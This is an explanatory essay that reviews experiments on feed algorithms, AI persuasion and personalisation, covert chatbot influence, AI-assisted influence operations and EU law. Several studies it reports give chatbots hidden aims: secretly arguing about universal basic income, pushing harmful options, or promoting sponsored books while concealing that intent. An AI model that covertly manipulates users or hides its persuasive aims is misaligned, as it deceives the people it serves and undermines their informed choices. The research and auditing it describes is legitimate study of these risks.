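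Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its ranked feed or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some had to switch feeds, and others kept the one they already used. The table shows the effects of switching, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
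|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the ranked feed on moved opinions to the right. For example, the share of users who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from about 20% to 25%. The ranked feed contained more posts by conservatives and political activists and fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. Switching the ranking off may therefore not reverse its effects, which could explain Meta's null results.

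This explanation is plausible but not certain. Only about 1,200 participants started with the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may react differently from other users in ways the survey didn't capture. The null result for switching the ranked feed off is fairly solid, because it comes from about 3,800 people. The effect of 0.12 is also modest. If opinions follow bell curves, a random person who switched to the ranked feed would be more conservative than a random person who didn't about 53% of the time. The experiment also doesn't show that X gained clicks because people's opinions changed, since engagement could have risen because the posts were more entertaining.

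Other researchers have changed the ranking directly. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which the combination of rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts down people's X feeds. After ten days, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other had narrowed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

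*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest test of this kind. It compared five new rankings of Facebook, Reddit and X feeds with the platforms' own among 9,386 Americans, for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some rankings favoured constructive posts, and one added news from varied sources. On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap in warmth by 1.5 points and reduced the study's main index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. With a reduction of that size, a random person with a new ranking would be less polarised than a random person without one about 51% of the time.

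That result is barely statistically significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes. The similar result from Piccardi's experiment makes it more believable. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones, which probably reduced the effects. If a platform changed everyone's feed, people might also start writing different posts.

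Changing a feed can therefore change some attitudes, usually slightly. None of these experiments tests whether a recommender learns to change people because doing so increases its reward. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a recommender that plans either one day or several months ahead, then showing everyone the same feed and comparing what the two groups choose.

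## Whether knowing the person makes an AI more persuasive

Suppose the grocer's chatbot recommends the expensive coffee to 100 customers who have never bought it. Without a recommendation, 10 would buy it. If the chatbot knows nothing about them, 29 would, and if it has read their past orders, 30 would. The chatbot that has read their orders persuades 20 extra customers, but its knowledge of them accounts for only one. To measure the effect of personal data, an experiment also needs a chatbot that argues just as hard without it, and several well-known experiments didn't include one.

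Most researchers in this field use "persuasion" in its broad sense, so their figures include some manipulation.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. They were not told whether the partner was a human or an AI. The table shows how much further their ratings moved than those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

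| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance.

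The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed, and it then tied with the coached debaters. Before that, debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The restricted AI still exchanged as many messages with each participant as before, so it had a similar chance to learn about them. If its lead had come from understanding its listeners better, some of that lead should have remained.

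The number of factual claims is a more likely explanation. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Accuracy mattered little, and participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. But the limits also changed the length and speed of replies, and long, instant replies may also have left people less time to think of objections.

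In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The contest also involved strangers communicating by text, so a trusted friend or an experienced salesperson in the same room might do better.

### Three ways to use personal data

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. To test whether personal data made the models more persuasive, they randomly varied whether the model knew anything about the participant in advance.

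The simplest method added the participant's initial rating of the proposal and their written explanation of it to the prompt. Another method was to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. About half of these came with the participant's rating, explanation and nine other details, such as age, political party and how important the issue was to them, so the model could learn which arguments had worked on which people.

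The third method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's attitude, rather than how much people would like it. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In the personalised version, the reward model also received the participant's details, so the choice of reply could depend on who the participant was.

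| Change | Extra shift in points |
|---|---|
| Personal data in the prompt | under 1 |
| Fine-tuning on personal data | under 1 |
| Reward model with personal data | under 1 |
| Average of the three personalisation methods | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Adding a reward model to open models | 2.3 |
| Adding a reward model to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
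| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |

The average gain from personalisation was 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). This gain is probably real, but it is about a twentieth of the 9.4 points by which a typical conversation changed attitudes. The gain from model size is less certain for commercial models, because their developers train them in different ways. For example, GPT-4.5 is thought to be much larger than the newer GPT-4o, but it was less persuasive.

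Information mattered most here too. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, so knowing the person had about the same effect as one or two more claims. But telling the newer GPT-4o to use information reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The added persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from false claims, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

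The comparison chatbot could still read the participant's replies. Someone who opposes a tax because of her heating bill will probably mention the bill, and any chatbot can then respond to it. The experiment therefore measures the value of knowing her in advance, which may be small because she reveals so much during the conversation. Conversations were 3 to 4 points more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, but they also contained more text, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the chatbot's responses to the individual.

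### When tailoring can help

Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose the grocer has two equally large groups of customers and two messages about the expensive coffee. The table shows how many points each message adds to each group's rating of the coffee.

| Message | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flavour | 12 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Farmers' pay | 8 | 10 | 9 |
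| Best message for each group | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Wrong message for each group | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |

If *f*(*m*, *x*) is the effect of message *m* on person *x*, the gain from perfect tailoring is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_m f(m,x)\right] - \max_m \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(m,x)\right] = 11 - 10.5 = 0.5$$

The gain is small because the message about flavour works well on everybody. But a study that compares the right message with the wrong one will find a difference of 2.5, five times the gain.

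The grocer must also guess each customer's group correctly. If it always sends the message that suits its guess, it has to be right 80% of the time to do as well as sending everyone the message about flavour. Traits inferred from online behaviour are rarely that reliable. Openness was the trait that Facebook likes predicted best, with a correlation of 0.43. Even so, someone the model places above average is above average only about 64% of the time. At that accuracy, the grocer's tailored messages would add 10.1 points, less than the 10.5 from the single message.

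### What earlier studies compared

Much of the evidence that personalisation works comes from studies like *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), which used an early version of ChatGPT to write iPhone adverts for people with different personalities. Participants saw an advert for extraverts beside one for introverts and rated which was more effective. More extraverted people leaned towards the extravert's advert, with a standardised effect of 0.40 among 120 people and 0.29 among 471. Openness and conscientiousness gave similar results, but agreeableness did not. Because these tests compare a matching advert with one written for the opposite personality, they don't show how either would do against a good advert written for everyone. They also measure which advert people consider more effective rather than which one persuades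 them, although later studies in the paper used other measures.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) has a similar limitation. People in the study found real political adverts from Facebook more persuasive when the adverts suited their level of openness. This shows that a close match is more persuasive than a poor one, but not that a campaign needs to know anyone's personality.

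*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the most cited result in favour of personalisation. 900 people debated a topic for about ten minutes with a human or with GPT-4, and some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these details than when it was a human without them.

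That comparison changes two things at once, the opponent and the data. GPT-4 without personal data raised the odds by 22% over the same human baseline, so the data multiplied the odds by

$$\frac{1.812}{1.219} \approx 1.49$$

The original paper reported this difference as significant, with a *p*-value of 0.04. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) changed the *p*-value to 0.07. The confidence interval for the effect of the data now runs from a 3% reduction in the odds to a 128% increase, so the experiment can't rule out either a large benefit or none.

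The importance of the comparison group is even clearer in a series of experiments by Lin and colleagues, described in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). In the first three experiments, every chatbot knew the participant's political preferences, and a later analysis ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added chatbots without that knowledge and found no significant difference between the two kinds.

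*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared donation appeals that were personalised, generic, or personalised for the wrong kind of person. The wrongly personalised appeals did worst in both studies. Correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one study, in which the human writers addressed people from their own demographic group. This is roughly the pattern in the coffee example, where a mismatch hurts more reliably than a match helps.

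### Which data a chatbot uses

The findings may also conflict because some data reveal little about what would persuade someone. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that political messages from GPT-4 were persuasive, but no more so when tailored to the reader's demographic attributes. Teeny and Matz objected that people may not care much about their demographic group, and that personality or moral values would be a better basis for tailoring. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their result didn't rule out AI benefiting from personalisation. GPT-4 may also have been inaccurate about what each group believes, a weakness that better models could overcome.

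The *Levers* experiments partly address the objection, because the models received people's own explanations of their views, which are much more specific than age or gender. The gain was still below 1 point. But the experiments didn't include personality or moral values, and nobody seems to have tested the effect of using those in conversation against an equally good generic chatbot on a similar scale. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

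How a chatbot uses personal data also affects how persuasive it is. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people whether a fictional city should follow experts' advice and set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier. A chatbot then argued against the experts, using the same points in every conversation. It was less persuasive when it announced that it would explain them through the participant's job, studies or hobby. Adding praise and emojis also made it less persuasive, though doing both together roughly restored the original effect. The plain chatbot reduced people's confidence in the experts most. In every version, most people who had first approved the budget then rejected it, and personalisation made no detectable difference to that decision. Relating an argument to someone's hobby may make it easier to follow without making it stronger.

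Live signals from the body could show an AI how a person is reacting at that moment. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argue with a chatbot that sometimes secretly received their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew about the signals, they rated the chatbot 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had them. Over the whole study, attitudes moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with signals and 26% of those without.

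The difference is large, but the study was very small. The chatbot that received the signals also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and it asked fewer questions. The instructions alone might have made it more forceful. Giving the chatbot the same instructions but another participant's signals would show whether it matters that the signals come from the person it is talking to.

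### From opinions to actions

Attitudes may be a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI models to try to persuade 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

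Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the effect on attitudes was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signatures (a correlation of 0.05). In the second experiment, prompting the model to give information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. The best strategy for signatures let the model combine all the techniques and raised them by 23.7 points.

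The small effect of personal data on attitudes may therefore not carry over to behaviour. The petition experiments didn't test personalisation, but they suggest another use for personal data. The effect on signatures was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so a campaign could use personal data to find these people and direct its chatbot at them, even if it gave them all the same message. Experiments on tailored messages don't measure this benefit.

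The AI also beat professionals at raising money. In the contest with human experts, canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for Save the Children asked participants to donate part of a £1 bonus. They raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with an unrelated chat, while the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

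### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied the grocer's situation more directly. They invited 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. The last column combines whether participants noticed any bias with how accurately they named the promoted books.

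| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The difference between 22.4% and 61.2% reflects both the change from search to chat and the instruction to persuade. Chat alone made no significant difference, so most of the effect came from the instruction. Labels and a warning reduced the effect only slightly, and not significantly. Hiding the intent to persuade reduced sponsored choices by about a third but made the influence much harder to notice.

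Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the conditions, so people who had been persuaded to choose a book seemed to value it about as much as others valued theirs. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each condition with a persuasive chatbot. The drop is evidence of some resentment, but most people didn't change their minds.

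The experiment can't show how much knowing its customers helped the chatbot persuade them. A reader who asks for a crime novel tells any chatbot which sponsored books to suggest, and no condition prevented the model from using such requests. A version in which the chatbot promoted the same book to everyone would help separate the effect of choosing a suitable book from the effect of the sales pitch.

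### Chatbots with hidden aims

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent and rated them again. Some agents tried to help, while others secretly promoted a harmful option. Some of the manipulative agents also had a list of established psychological tactics.

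In financial decisions, participants switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the manipulative agent, 60% with the manipulative agent that also had the list of tactics, and 28% with the helpful agent, although the paper's abstract gives 36% for the helpful agent. In emotional decisions, the figures were 42%, 42% and 13%. Giving the agent a hidden aim was evidently enough to sway people, and the list of tactics added almost nothing. Most participants still considered the manipulative agents helpful. They had no real money or friendships at stake, so they may have followed the advice more readily than they would in real life.

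People with lower self-esteem switched to harmful financial options somewhat more often. The analysis covered many traits, so this could be a chance finding. If it is real, a dishonest seller could use personal data to find easy targets, even if everyone got the same sales pitch.

Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered more people and gave some decisions real consequences. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. In one version, they told the model to pursue a hidden goal with manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A control group read one-sided information cards. Afterwards, participants decided whether to commit to an action in principle and whether to put money behind their view.

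The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and between countries. Results from British voters may therefore not apply to Indian patients. Using manipulative tactics more often didn't consistently make the model more successful, which fits the 233-person trial, where the list of tactics had only a small effect. A company that checks its chatbot only for manipulative language could miss influence that works without it.

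### Five days of advice

Trust has little time to develop in a single conversation. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant, and a third group's had neither.

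All three groups felt closer to their chatbot each day and considered it more competent and useful. Personalisation made no detectable difference to any of this, although people noticed it. Repeated contact was apparently enough to build trust. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The chatbot with a memory had no stored information about the person yet, so knowledge of the person can't explain the result. But it had instructions to personalise its answers, which may have made it seem presumptuous. Willingness to follow advice then rose in every group, and the group with the questionnaire largely caught up.

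The researchers measured over-reliance by having participants judge the chatbot's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. Personalisation didn't lead people to accept more of the impossible suggestions. Participants whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this analysis was exploratory and didn't correct for the number of tests.

After the five days, people whose chatbot either had a memory or had no personal data were less comfortable asking other people for advice. The questionnaire group didn't show the same decline in comfort with asking friends and experts. Perhaps a chatbot that recites facts from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and less like a replacement for a friend, but the study didn't test this explanation.

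Memory also seemed to encourage people to reveal more. The number of personal details in their messages grew faster from day to day than in the group without personalisation, even though they didn't report being more open. A chatbot with a memory may therefore collect more of the data it uses to personalise its answers. These chatbots weren't selling anything, so the study doesn't show whether a persuader could use those extra details to influence people over months.

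## Influence on whole populations: reach, evidence and law

Most persuasion experiments pay people to have a particular conversation, so they measure what happens once it has begun. The effect on a whole population also depends on how many people would have that conversation unpaid, how long the effect lasts and what else they hear. Multiplying four factors gives a rough estimate:

$$\text{average shift} = r \times x \times d \times k$$

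Here *r* is the share of the population that uses a service, *x* is the share of its users who receive the message, *d* is the average shift among those who receive it, and *k* is the share of that shift remaining when it matters, for example on polling day. Suppose 40% of a country's adults use a chatbot and half of them hear its argument for a bus subsidy. The argument moves those who hear it by an average of 10 points on a 100-point scale, and a fifth of the shift lasts until the vote. The average adult then moves by 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.4 points. If a rival chatbot argues the other way equally well and reaches half as many people, the net shift is 0.2 points.

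The factors may also depend on one another. People who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change. The effect on the people a chatbot would reach may therefore be smaller than the effect measured on average participants.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured several of these factors in one experiment. They invited almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email to use a new chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second also kept it, but at the end of the study argued openly with a chatbot once about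 universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions. The third group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each participant's view of UBI for eight weeks.

The covert chatbot could add one or two sentences about UBI, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation was about a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation. The table shows how far people moved towards the side the chatbot argued for, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

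| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect on attitudes is barely distinguishable from zero, and the effect on support for the monthly payment isn't distinguishable from zero. The open conversation's effect on attitudes was about ten times as large.

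Lack of exposure explains only part of this gap. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. The secret instructions led an extra 51% of people to have a conversation that argued the assigned side, beyond those who would have had one anyway. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on each of them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. Full exposure would therefore have doubled the average effect, to about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

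The rest of the gap probably reflects how little the covert chatbot said about UBI. It used a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. The models were able to persuade people, since the same two moved attitudes by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a separate test with open conversations about UBI.

Repeating the covert argument didn't seem to make it more persuasive. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard it 1.9 times on average, compared with 0.8 times for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up.

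The effect may also have faded quickly. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a suitable conversation in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the last week. People with more recent conversations may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. In an earlier test on the same service, a chatbot made participants more positive about social media by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up survey on UBI because the first effect was so small, so we don't know how long it lasted.

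The experiment covers a single issue, chosen because few Americans have firm opinions on it. The researchers expect smaller effects on more divisive questions. They also paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which probably created more opportunities to persuade them than ordinary use would. The share of Democrats was higher among participants than among voters in the three states. Participants also knew that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. The researchers designed the chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions, so a company that trained a model specifically to persuade might have a larger effect.

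### From users to voters

Suppose a country has 100 million adults and 30 million of them use one chatbot. If eight weeks of covert argument raised support for a policy among users by 1 percentage point, it would add 300,000 supporters, or 0.3% of adults. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 480,000 to a gain of 1.1 million. In a vote, 300,000 people switching from no to yes would change the margin by 600,000, which could decide a close contest. The company could get the same result by holding open conversations with about 5% of its users, if those conversations raised support among them by 21 percentage points.

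This estimate assumes that the effect lasts until the vote and that nobody argues back. It also applies the experiment's average effect to a different kind of campaign. The experiment pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, but a company that wanted UBI could gain votes only among people who didn't already support it.

Opportunities to persuade also vary over time. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week that autumn concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share concerning elections or voting was more than 5% on Election Day. Most people wanted information, but people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in contests such as judicial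 elections and ballot measures. A biased chatbot might have the most influence in those contests, because voters know little about the choices and would get its advice just before voting.

### Why the influence could be large

The covert chatbot had to wait for someone to mention money or work, but a personal agent with access to a person's email, calendar and shopping accounts could influence her without such an opening, by choosing which messages she sees first and which coffee goes into her basket. It might not need to persuade her. In the retirement plans described at the start, automatic enrolment at least doubled participation without any argument. An agent that fills in forms and places orders routinely sets such defaults. If agents did the weekly shopping for a million households and switched 5% of the baskets to one brand, that brand would gain 50,000 sales a week.

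This influence is more worrying when it is concentrated in a few companies. Suppose 100 separate companies each move public opinion by 0.1 points in a random direction. Most of the pushes cancel, and the total is typically about 1 point. If one company runs all 100 services and pushes the same way, the total is 10 points. Online advertising is an example of a concentrated market for influence. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (Zard, 2024) cites a finding that 80% of the £14 billion spent on online advertising in the UK in 2019 went to platforms run by Google and Meta.

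Behavioural data can be used to influence shopping habits as well as political opinions. Zard describes how the American retailer Target built a pregnancy score from the purchases of customers who had said they were pregnant. It then sent material such as booklets about nappies to other customers with similar purchases. A company that predicts a change like pregnancy can reach people as they are forming new habits, when they have no firm preferences. Zard regards manipulation as the most serious problem with behavioural advertising, but the article analyses the concept and doesn't measure how much people's choices change.

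A provider could also spread its influence across hundreds of topics, with each push too small for users to notice. The effect didn't build up in the UBI experiment, which is some evidence that small pushes on a single topic don't accumulate. But we can't infer from it what would happen if many related answers leaned the same way for years.

### Why it may stay small

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. A chatbot can write an argument for almost nothing, but a campaign still has to pay to reach the reader. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign, but much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing.

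People may also notice that a chatbot is trying to influence them. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press soon reported it. The UBI chatbot was much subtler, yet its users were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them (a difference of about 0.13 points on a five-point scale). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they didn't trust it less or use it measurably less during the eight weeks. The threat of losing customers is therefore real but weak, especially if leaving means moving years of stored information to another service.

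Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders can also check a chatbot's output for covert persuasion. Their chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of conversations, so an auditor who sent it 100 everyday messages would expect three or four mentions and could compare that rate with other chatbots' rates. The method works less well if the auditor doesn't know which topic to look for, or if a chatbot treats only certain users differently. An agent's omissions are even harder to detect, because users won't know to complain about an offer they never saw.

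In elections, opponents, journalists and friends also protect people from influence by arguing back. Few people would argue against someone switching to another brand of coffee. The case against large effects is therefore stronger for public arguments about politics than for private choices that people hand over to an agent.

### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known example of supposed mass influence is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. A researcher's personality quiz on Facebook had collected data on the people who took it and on their friends. Facebook estimated that this covered up to 87 million users. The company said it could use such data to tailor political messages to people's personalities.

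Facebook's failure to protect the data is well established, but we don't know whether Cambridge Analytica's adverts changed how people voted. Nobody randomly withheld the adverts from some voters, so we can't compare people who saw them with similar people who didn't. The UK's data protection regulator seized the company's servers and reported in 2020 that the company had used mostly standard methods and widely available technology, and that the company's own staff doubted the methods' accuracy. The regulator also found that the company had not taken part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries.

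Later research gives little reason to believe the sales pitch. Facebook likes predict personality only roughly, and tailoring a message usually adds little to a message that works well on everyone. A review of 49 field experiments, cited by Velez and colleagues, found that campaign contact has minimal persuasive effects in general elections. But fewer than 40,000 voters switching sides in three states would have changed the result of the 2016 election, so even a very small effect could have mattered. No available evidence shows whether there was one.

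### Campaigns that used ChatGPT

In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind two foreign influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. It described both campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*.

The Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees, not ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of the centre's published research. With ChatGPT's help, the operators forged documents that they passed off as leaks, and wrote scripts for audio recordings. Fact-checkers and officials responded to some of the campaign's claims after they had spread widely.

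NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes what OpenAI considers the widest-reaching influence operation it has found so far. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed one such event. A Polish report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera.

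The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. Unlike the articles, the comments did not come with an outlet's existing audience, which fits Simon's argument about attention.

Nobody has measured whether either campaign changed opinions. Follower counts are weak evidence of exposure. If 1% of 2 million followers read an article and 2% of those readers changed their minds, it would have persuaded 400 people. The operators' own reports are unreliable too, because the Russians took credit for events they hadn't caused and, like Cambridge Analytica, had an interest in exaggerating their influence.

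The Russians used AI mostly to write reports to their superiors, which helped OpenAI catch them. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, thinks AI was more valuable to the Iranians because it produced English that editors accepted as authentic. OpenAI concluded that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before the AI age, with AI making some of the work easier. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* describes another Russian campaign, which used ChatGPT to help write posts promoting a website that ranked countries by "sovereignty". According to OpenAI, that campaign appears to have reached relatively small audiences.

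These cases are evidence that using AI doesn't guarantee reach. But they aren't a fair sample, because OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches on its own services. A more careful group could run an open model on its own computers.

### What EU law forbids

Three EU laws limit different parts of this process.

| Law | Main limits on influence | In force | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Bans harmful manipulation and harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities | Bans since February 2025, fines since August 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
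| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms must offer a feed without profiling | Since August 2023 for the first such platforms | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Political advertising regulation | Requires labels and restricts targeting | Since October 2025 | 6% of worldwide turnover |

The AI Act's ban on manipulation covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to take a decision they otherwise wouldn't have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant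 harm.

The second ban would clearly cover a lender's chatbot that picks out people in debt and talks them into loans they can't repay. The covert UBI chatbot would be a much harder case. Its secret instructions look deceptive, but a regulator would struggle to show that a shift of 0.05 points on a five-point scale significantly harmed anyone. It might help the regulator that the bans also cover harm to groups, and that the Act's preamble says harm can accumulate over time. Even so, the harm threshold is easier to apply to a large injury to a few people than to a tiny effect on millions. The preamble also says that common and lawful advertising practices aren't manipulative in themselves. The Act requires measures such as risk management and human oversight for AI systems intended to influence votes, rather than banning them.

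National authorities enforce these bans, and several countries missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them. No authority appears to have announced a fine under either ban by early 2026.

The Digital Services Act has produced more visible results. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep their choice of a feed without profiling, because the apps kept switching them back to the profiled one. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for its misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate archive of adverts and restrictions on researchers' access to data. The Act also forbids platforms to target adverts using profiles built on sensitive data such as political opinions, or to show children adverts based on profiling. The right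 to a feed without profiling may do little for people who have already used a profiled one, since switching off the ranked feed in the experiment on X did not detectably reverse its political effects.

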